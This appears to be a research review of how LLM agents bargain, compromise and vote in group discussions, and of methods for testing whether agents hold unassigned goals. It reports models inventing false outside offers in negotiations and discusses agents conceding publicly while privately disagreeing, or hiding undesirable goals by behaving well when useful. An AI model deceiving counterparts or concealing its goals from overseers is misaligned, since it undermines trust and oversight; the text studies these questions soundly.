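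The bargaining moves differ from the earlier ones because an agent gives way in order to get something in return. For example, B offers to drop the word "neglects" if the agents record the author's anger. Accuracy alone cannot explain this offer, since recording the anger has no bearing on whether "neglects" accurately describes the comment. Coders can therefore ask whether an agent's reason for giving way would still hold if its peer gave nothing in return.

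The word "if" is not a reliable sign of bargaining. An agent that says it would accept a label "if we remove 'neglects'" may only mean that the rest of the label is correct. An agent that refuses to record anger because the comment doesn't sound angry is making an argument rather than a threat. A refusal is a threat only if the peer would be worse off should the group fail to agree, which may not be the case when the program takes a majority vote after a fixed number of rounds.

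Unexplained concessions are especially ambiguous. B may have yielded to pressure, lost track of the question, or changed its answer as it would have alone. A blended answer, like the blended label in the annotation experiment, is not much clearer. Even an explicit trade can simply repeat phrasing common in human meetings, so one bargaining move is weaker evidence of negotiation than a pattern that changes when the agents' interests change.

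### Bargaining with assigned stakes

Experimenters can create a conflict of interests by giving agents different payoffs. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, did this with a negotiation exercise in which six parties discuss a project such as an airport. They have to settle five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a minimum score that it needs. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the one that proposes the project and the one that funds it. About 55 deals meet this condition. With a final deal *π*, party *i* receives

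$$U_i = \begin{cases} S_i(\pi) & \text{if the deal passes,}\\ B_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *S*ᵢ is the party's score for the deal and *B*ᵢ is what it gets if negotiations fail.

These scores make concessions measurable. If a party makes three successive proposals worth 100, 85 and 70 points to itself, it has given up 30 points, however it describes them. In the more successful discussions among GPT-4 agents, the project's proposer suggested deals that were gradually worse for itself and better for the group on average. The agents had instructions to seek a balanced deal, so this pattern does not show that they would compromise without being asked. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the design is still useful because it separates what agents give up from how agreeable they sound.

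Labelling discussions have no such scores. Researchers can measure how far an agent moves from its first label, but not how much it loses by moving, which may be nothing if it has no stake in the label.

Even with known payoffs, measures of bargaining can be misleading. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had models negotiate the price of a house. The house was worth $235,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, so any price in between would benefit both. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

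$$y(x) = d + b\tanh(ax-c),$$

where *y* is the offer in round *x*, *a* is how abruptly offers change and *b* is half the total movement. The numbers *c* and *d* set the timing and the middle of the curve. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|*a*| rounds, so in a negotiation of *T* rounds they define rigidity as

$$\text{CRI} = 1-\frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}.$$

An index near 1 means that an agent made its concessions in a short burst, and an index near 0 means that it spread them out. Human buyers in an earlier experiment averaged about 0.64, while GPT-4.1 mini buyers had an index of 0.008. Shah and colleagues interpret this as over-compliance, but the index measures the pace of concessions and doesn't show which side gave up more. When GPT-4.1 mini played both sides, the typical price was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire $10,000 of possible gain. If either side was over-compliant,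 it was the seller, which often revealed its minimum price despite instructions not to. The negotiations also had only five or six rounds, which left few offers for estimating the curves' four parameters.

Some of the language in these negotiations points more clearly to bargaining. As a buyer, o4-mini used trades across issues in 6 per cent of cases. It also invented outside offers in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for humans. A false outside offer can help a party get a better price, but it would not make a thematic label more accurate.

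Bargaining also varies with language, even when the stakes stay the same. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one type of game, an agent proposed how to divide a sum, typically 100 units, and its peer could accept the split or leave both with nothing. The average first offer was 43.3 units in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. The average in Gujarati was almost the same as in English, but agents accepted 84 per cent of proposals in Gujarati and 93 per cent in English. Discussions were also longer in all three Indian languages than in English. Researchers therefore cannot infer the size of a conflict just from how much agents bargain.

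Models do not always reach agreement when something is at stake. *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* reports that success rates in role-play negotiations were 50 to 80 per cent lower when agents were not explicitly told to cooperate. By contrast, nearly all of Batra and colleagues' debating groups became unanimous. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results are evidence that models do not readily agree in every setting.

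### Making laws for points

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), a simulation of lawmaking, falls between a labelling discussion and a negotiation with private interests. It presented models with legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. Agents had no roles or political views to represent, but they had a small assigned stake because a winning proposal earned 10 points and an undecided vote earned 5.

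In a group of ten different models, agents voted for their own proposals between 3 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Voting for oneself would usually earn more points, since a vote for a peer seldom earns anything in the same round. Agents may have voted for the rules they judged best, or voted for peers to get votes in return. But agents returned a peer's vote only 16 per cent of the time, not far above the roughly 10 per cent that random voting would produce in a group of ten, so the votes look more like deliberation than an exchange of favours.

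In groups of copies, agents returned 45 per cent of votes, and one model, Llama 2, voted for itself 87 per cent of the time. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity reduces both self-support and reciprocity. However, the groups of copies had five agents instead of ten, so random voting would already double both rates, from about 10 to about 20 per cent. Group size does not explain the whole difference in reciprocity, but it fully explains another result. The researchers report that the density of voting links rose from 0.11 to 0.25 in groups of copies and treat this as a sign of denser support. If every agent casts one vote, the density is

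$$\frac{n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{n-1},$$

which is 1/9 for ten agents and 1/4 for five, whoever votes for whom.

The paper also describes agents as forming alliances and betraying trust. It measures alliances by whether an agent belonged to the winning bloc, the agents who voted for the winning proposal. Two agents that separately preferred the same well-written rule would look like allies, and one that preferred a different rule in the next round would look like a defector. Agents moved into or out of the winning bloc in 39 per cent of consecutive rounds in mixed groups and 36 per cent in groups of copies, but neither figure shows that they coordinated their votes.

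The evidence of uneven success is stronger. Of 120 rounds among the ten models, 90 had a winner, so an even split would have given each model nine wins. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Llama 3 did poorly even though it voted for itself more often than any other model in these groups. But the wins do not show whether DeepSeek-R1 argued more persuasively or wrote rules that its peers would have preferred without any justification. Hiding the justifications from some voters would distinguish these explanations.

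### Compromise when one agent knows more

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, measured compromise in teams with no assigned stakes. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds, speaking in random order, then voted on the answer. One task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent received expert information about the items. A ranking's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions.

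In some runs, the researchers told the team who the expert was and instructed everyone to start from the expert's ranking. This gave one agent a kind of authority, so those runs were no longer role-free. Naming the expert this way made little difference on the moon task, where the average error was 25.4 with the expert named and 25.1 without. A team in which all four agents had the expert information had an error of only 16.2, so discussion itself does not explain the poor result.

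Pappu and colleagues then had Gemini 3.0 Pro code the conversations in which the expert was named, with a scheme based partly on negotiation research. When an agent without expert information disagreed with the expert, its message could count as deference if it adopted the expert's view or as compromise if it suggested a middle position. The expert could hold its position or give way. Two human annotators agreed with 94 per cent of Gemini's codes on a sample of 50 conversations.

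| | Moon landing | Lost at sea | Student election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's error when working alone | 14.8 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Team's error with the expert named | 25.4 | 30.6 | 4.6 |
| Correlation of the shortfall with compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| With deference | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| With the expert giving way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The shortfall is the team's error minus the expert's. Teams that compromised more had a larger shortfall on the moon and election tasks, where compromise accounts for about 30 per cent and 48 per cent of the variation, respectively. No correlation was statistically significant on the lost-at-sea task.

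Compromise may not be the only reason that teams which compromised more ranked items worse. A team that starts far from the expert's ranking has more disagreements in which to suggest a middle position. Each analysis also pooled about 30 conversations from three mixtures of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a mixture that compromised more and ranked items worse could produce some of the correlation. A stronger test would replace individual compromise messages with deferential ones and let the discussion continue.

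The paper's headline result also needs a qualification, because the teams did not know who the expert was. On five sets of test questions, stronger teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of an ideal team that always picks a correct member if it has one. When the researchers named an expert for each question, the gap shrank to between about 4 and 24 per cent, and the teams beat their best single model on four of the five tests. These results overstate how well the teams would do without that help, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide whom to name. Still, they show that agents can make use of a known expert, though incompletely.

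The transcripts are more useful for studying bargaining than the size of the gap. In one moon discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater should not move up the list. A peer acknowledged the argument, then wrote "I propose a compromise" and suggested eighth place for the heater. The agents had been prompted to avoid compromising or averaging, and all of them had the same task of producing the best ranking. A compromise on price can give both sides in a negotiation part of what they want, but here the peer proposed one even though no agent stood to gain from the heater's position.

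## What negotiation-like behaviour shows about an agent's goals

A person who proposes a compromise in a meeting probably wants something, such as a fair result or a quick end to the meeting, but it is much less clear what the agent that proposed a compromise over the heater could have wanted. Parfenova and colleagues raise a similar problem in their introduction, where they write that convergence between models could reflect shared understanding, copied wording or some other surface process. They analysed only what the agents wrote, which can't show which of these explanations is right. Yet their abstract refers to "emergent coordination strategies", which suggests that the agents had goals, since a strategy normally serves one.

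### How researchers measure goals

An agent with a goal tends to bring about a certain outcome even when changed circumstances require different means. A wind-up toy and a dog that wants to go out may both head for a door in the same way. If someone puts a chair in their path, the toy keeps pushing against it, while the dog walks round it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define the strength of a goal by how well it predicts a system's choices. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. For a single choice, the score is

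$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln p_\beta(d\mid s)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\Big],\qquad p_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta U(d,s)}.$$

Here *d* is the choice, *s* is the situation and *n* is the number of options. *U* is how much the choice is worth to an agent with the supposed goal, and *β* is how reliably such an agent picks the better option. The best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

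An agent's behaviour gives little evidence of a goal that is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a simple navigation task, even perfect play scored lower on their measure of goal-directedness, because a program could more easily reach the target by accident. In the compassion discussion, most of the first labels already mentioned compassion, so an agent determined to get that theme into the final label would hardly have stood out.

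MacDermott and colleagues also warn against applying the score to a language model's own text, because some imaginable goal would reward exactly those words, whatever they are. A useful test has to check whether the agent pursues an outcome outside its messages, such as the group's final label, and has to do so under varied circumstances. A mouse that always turns left seems to be after the cheese if the cheese is always on the left. Researchers therefore can't calculate the score from transcripts alone.

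Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent may pursue a goal incompetently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieved with what they were capable of:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}.$$

*R* is the actual result, *R*₀ is the result of random choices, and *R*_c is the result the model would get by using its abilities fully. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. A model would score 0.75 if its towers averaged 15.9 cm, compared with 15.0 cm for random choices and 16.2 cm for full use of its abilities.

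Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then took one per block.

In another task, the tower fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Counting repetitions doesn't separate deliberate persistence towards a goal from habit, because Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating an action. The same problem arises when an agent repeats its label for three rounds. The study also measured only goals stated in the prompt, whereas in a discussion without roles the question is whether an agent has a goal that nobody gave it.

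Later work changed the circumstances more systematically. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids to a marked square. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and destination, made no significant difference to the model's performance. This is good evidence that it was heading for the destination rather than favouring a direction.

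Some grids also contained a key but no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves went towards it. This is more likely to be because keys are usually worth collecting in such puzzles than because the model had collecting them as a goal. Similarly, a model may produce the phrase "I propose a compromise" where it serves no purpose because the phrase is often useful in meetings.

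### Whether to speak of goals at all

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the most permissive answer. His *True Believers* (1981) describes a method of prediction called the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. He applies the method to people, clams, chess computers and thermostats.

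On Dennett's view, researchers can attribute a goal to a model without finding it inside the model, but only if the attribution yields many successful predictions. One counter-proposal provides almost none. Dennett also points out that language can make desires look too precise. If a waiter asks a customer who ordered baked beans how many they want, any number they give will be more precise than their desire. A labelling prompt has the same effect, because an agent must choose exact words even if a dozen other phrases would have done as well.

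Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies Dennett's method to chatbots and finds many beliefs but only one desire, which is to play what Frankish calls the chat game, giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. A chess computer's moves make sense if it wants to play chess, even if it doesn't also want to win money or impress people. Similarly, an agent may concede because a concession is a good next move in the conversation.

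Frankish sees no grounds for attributing more desires to a system that has no needs and only produces text, whereas people's words fit into a much larger pattern of actions. The argument is weaker for agents that can also edit files or send emails, because what they write may connect with what they do.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, prefer to describe a model as playing a character. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot asked to think of an object will reveal one at the end. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its previous answers, because it had never settled on one. Researchers could test a discussion in the same way, by regenerating an agent's defence of its label 50 times from the same point. If the reasons vary widely, the one in the transcript probably did not reflect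 a settled motive.

Shanahan and colleagues focus on models that companies have not yet trained further as assistants. They also note that an agent could write its object down in hidden text, as models that reason before answering can. They concede that the difference between playing a character with goals and having goals matters less once the character's actions have real effects.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take seriously the possibility that language models have real beliefs and desires. They argue that the models meet key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. But representing the world isn't enough for a desire, and they treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question.

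Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, are more concerned with standards of evidence. They criticise research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then collected stories such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, without checking how often such striking combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

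A transcript in which agents reach an impressive compromise is a similar kind of anecdote. To learn anything from it, researchers need to know how often agents offer compromises, including when there is nothing to compromise about. Summerfield and colleagues want better tests because they take seriously the possibility that AI systems could have undesirable goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any test of an agent's goals could be objective. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same behaviour fits all three. A second mouse makes goals harder to identify. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To find out which, the other mouse has to consider what the first expects of it. Calculating every agent's best choices soon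 becomes impractical.

This is a serious objection to giving each agent in a group a single score for how goal-directed it is, but it is less damaging to narrower tests. If an agent defends a label containing the word "workers", researchers can replace the word with "staff" and see whether the agent still defends the label. This could rule out some descriptions of the agent's goals, though it would not reveal everything about them.

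### Agreement without instruction or reward

Agents can reach agreement even when nothing in their prompts gives them a reason to. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo and colleagues gave groups of agents two equivalent options. One agent at a time read the current choices of all the others and chose again. According to ScienceAlert, which reported on the study when it appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most of the ten models still tended to pick the more popular option, and groups often became unanimous.

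The pattern matched a physicist's model of a magnet, in which many atoms line up in the same direction. In that model, the probability of choosing the first option is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\tanh(\beta m)\big),$$

where *m* is the first option's share minus the second's. The number *β* corresponds to what the researchers call the majority force. If 60 per cent of the group favours the first option, *m* is 0.2. With a *β* of 2, the next agent chooses that option 69 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With a *β* of 1, the figure is just under 60 per cent and the majority does not grow.

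The force varied between models and weakened in larger groups. Llama 3 70B could reach consensus in groups of up to about 30 agents, GPT-4o in groups of about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of 1,000, the largest size the researchers tried. They caution that describing the agents in human-sounding terms does not mean the agents have minds. Groups also settled on one label in Minegishi and colleagues' naming game, where the prompt mentioned no reward either.

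Agents with opposing views can also follow a simple pattern. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. Let *b* be the probability that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round, and *a* the probability that an agreeing pair disagrees again. The share of pairs in agreement after *t* rounds is then

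$$p(t)=\frac{b}{a+b}\Big(1-(1-a-b)^t\Big).$$

If *b* were 0.15 and *a* were 0.05, half of the pairs would agree after five rounds and three quarters would agree in the long run. Across three models and five sets of questions, this formula's estimates of the rate of agreement were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a constant rate.

Neither formula includes anything about what an agent wants, so agreement alone is no reason to attribute a goal to the agents. They may still have goals, since a simple equation can also describe a crowd leaving a stadium, even though everyone in it has somewhere to go.

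Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, goes further and describes an innate tendency to seek consensus. In 362 debates between two small Llama agents, the average cosine similarity of their final positions was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, although nobody had told them to agree. But the agents had personas and assigned incentives, and a moderator supervised them. Reza reports no comparison with agents that never met. When two agents based on another model had contrarian personas, they agreed much less consistently, so the tendency depends on the model, the prompt or both.

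### Rival explanations

At least six things could lead an agent to make a counter-proposal or concession, and they predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What the agent should do if it is correct |
|---|---|
| It judges one answer to be better | Defend the same content under any name, but give it up for a good reason |
| It is attached to text marked as its own | Defend whatever appears under its name, even a peer's label |
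| It copies steadily from its context | Follow the mix of labels in the prompt, whatever they mean |
| It imitates human meetings | Make offers whenever the text resembles a meeting, even if nothing depends on the result |
| Training has made it agreeable | Give way to weak and strong arguments alike, especially where peers can see |
| It prefers a certain outcome | Defend the same content under any name, and try another way if the first fails |

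Several of these causes can operate at once. Batra and colleagues' label swaps support the idea that models are attached to text marked as their own, and the naming game shows how far copying can go. Du and colleagues suspected that trained agreeableness influenced the models in their debates.

A short transcript usually fits more than one explanation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a much simpler setting, where a program infers the desires, beliefs and goals of simulated agents from the routes they take. Early in a route, several explanations fit equally well. The researchers could check the program's answers only because they knew each simulated agent's desires and beliefs. They also assumed that the agents had such states and moved fairly efficiently towards their goals. Those assumptions are in dispute for language models.

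### Tests that can tell them apart

Suppose an agent labelling the comment about the last bus keeps defending "Neglect of night workers" against a peer's "Poor public transport". The simplest test is to swap the names on the two labels and generate the agent's next message again. If the agent now defends "Poor public transport", it was probably defending whichever label appeared under its name. If it still defends "Neglect of night workers", something about the label's content affects its choice.

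To test for copying, researchers can assign each label a letter, shuffle the assignments, and vary how often each label appears in the prompt. An agent that keeps choosing option B, or whichever label appears most often, isn't responding to the content. Rewording "night workers" as "late-shift staff" would show whether the agent's choice depends on the phrase or the idea.

Changing the stakes helps to show whether an agent is imitating meetings. Researchers could tell the agent in one version that comments labelled as being about workers will go into a report on employment, and in another that nobody will use the labels. A judgement about accuracy should be the same in both. If the agent makes just as many conditional offers and threats when nobody will use the labels, it is probably reproducing the way people talk in meetings.

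The prompt should describe these consequences without telling the agent to care about them, because an agent that does as it is told has not shown a goal of its own. Summerfield and colleagues criticise experiments in which researchers told a model to achieve something at all costs and then treated its persistence as alarming.

Another test is to block one route to a possible goal and see whether the agent takes a different one. After the group has rejected the workers label, the agent could be given the chance to write the group's summary. If it mentions workers there, it has found a new way to include them, although it may simply consider them relevant. Letting the agent choose which comments the group labels next would be a better test, because accuracy doesn't matter to that choice. An agent disposed to draw attention to workers should pick comments about jobs.

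Finally, researchers should repeat the tests with other comments and kinds of task. A preference that appears with one comment about a bus may be a reasonable reading of that comment. If the agent also mentions workers in its labels for comments about parks and restaurants, their relevance to the comment is a less convincing explanation.

### Private and public answers

Models trained to be agreeable should be most agreeable in messages that their peers will read. Researchers can test this by asking every agent for a second, private answer. An agent that concedes in public but keeps its original answer in private has not been persuaded, while one that changes both may have been.

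Qian's committees come close to this design. Agents saw their peers' replies, but not which option each peer chose or how far it rated itself as agreeing. A judge model read the replies without seeing the ratings. Of the replies that agents had privately rated as leaning towards agreement, the judge classed 19 to 28 per cent as strong agreement, so agents' replies sometimes sounded more agreeable than their ratings.

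Strong agreement was linked to switching in one situation, when a peer had disagreed mildly and the agent then privately reported strong agreement with it. These agents switched options every time in pairs from the same model or family, and 55 per cent of the time in pairs from different families. Agents that reported mild disagreement in return switched at most 3 per cent of the time. However, a private report is still text that the model generates from the same context, so it does not directly show what the model believes.

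Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise agreement from a model's internal activity at the moment it chose an option. When a model changed its stance, its answers showed agreement before the internal signal had fully shifted. This lag is consistent with the agents conceding outwardly while still disagreeing inwardly, but does not establish it.

The method can't yet show that a particular agent still privately disagrees after changing its answer. The classifier learned to recognise agreement from the models' stated choices, so its output isn't an independent record of private opinion. The agents also had opposing personas, which could have left traces in the internal signal after the answer changed. Within individual conversations, the signal changed direction at more than half of the turns on average, and the pattern became clear only when Simhi and colleagues averaged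 many conversations.

### How much a counter-proposal should count

Some invented numbers show how little a single counter-proposal adds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent holds a stable preference for certain content, such as mentioning workers. It would make a counter-proposal 80 per cent of the time if it has the preference and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the preference after one counter-proposal is

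$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.6\times0.9}\approx 0.13.$$

The observation raises 10 per cent to only 13, because agents without the preference make counter-proposals nearly as often. Now suppose that researchers swap the names on the labels and the agent goes on defending the same content. This would happen 70 per cent of the time with the preference and 10 per cent without it. Starting again from 10 per cent, this result alone gives

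$$\frac{0.7\times0.1}{0.7\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}\approx 0.44.$$

If the two observations are independent, together they give a probability of about 51 per cent. Treating ten counter-proposals in one discussion as independent would raise it to 66 per cent, but this would overcount them, because an agent reads its own earlier proposals and may just repeat them. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 1 per cent would reach only 7 per cent after the swap.

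The 44 per cent is only the probability that an agent has a stable preference for certain content, and that preference may just reflect its view of what is accurate. For example, an agent may consistently mention workers because it thinks the comment is about them. If only one in ten of these preferences reflects something other than accuracy, the probability that the agent has a goal beyond accuracy is about 4 per cent.

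Better evidence would change that figure much more. Suppose the agent gives up some of its accuracy score to bring in workers by another route, and that an agent with such a goal is 25 times as likely to do this as an agent without one. The probability that the agent has the goal then rises from 4 to about 53 per cent.

### Stronger evidence of an unassigned goal

The most convincing evidence of a goal would be an agent that pursues the same outcome across different tasks, even when this makes it do worse at the task it was given, and changes its methods when one stops working. For example, it might describe comments about parks in terms of the people who work there, even after learning that this lowers its score. When the group stops allowing changes to the labels, it might use its turn to select more comments about jobs.

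Copying would not explain this behaviour if the new prompts contained none of the agent's earlier labels. Trained agreeableness would not explain why the agent kept going against its peers' wishes, and aiming for accuracy would not explain what it gave up. A habit of writing about work might explain the labels, but hardly the choice of comments. The annotation experiment did not include such a test.

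Cooperative talk is equally weak evidence that an agent lacks such a goal. With the same invented numbers, the chance that an agent holds the preference falls from 10 per cent to about 5 if it makes no counter-proposal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system can score low because researchers measured the wrong outcome. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with undesirable goals might behave well whenever doing so is useful to it.

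A quick concession could even serve a goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that companies may train models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly. An agent disposed to end discussions early might accept any label its peers suggest, and so look like the most accommodating member of the group in the transcript. Researchers could test this by adding an extra round every time an agent gives way. If the agent then became harder to persuade, it had probably been conceding to finish sooner.
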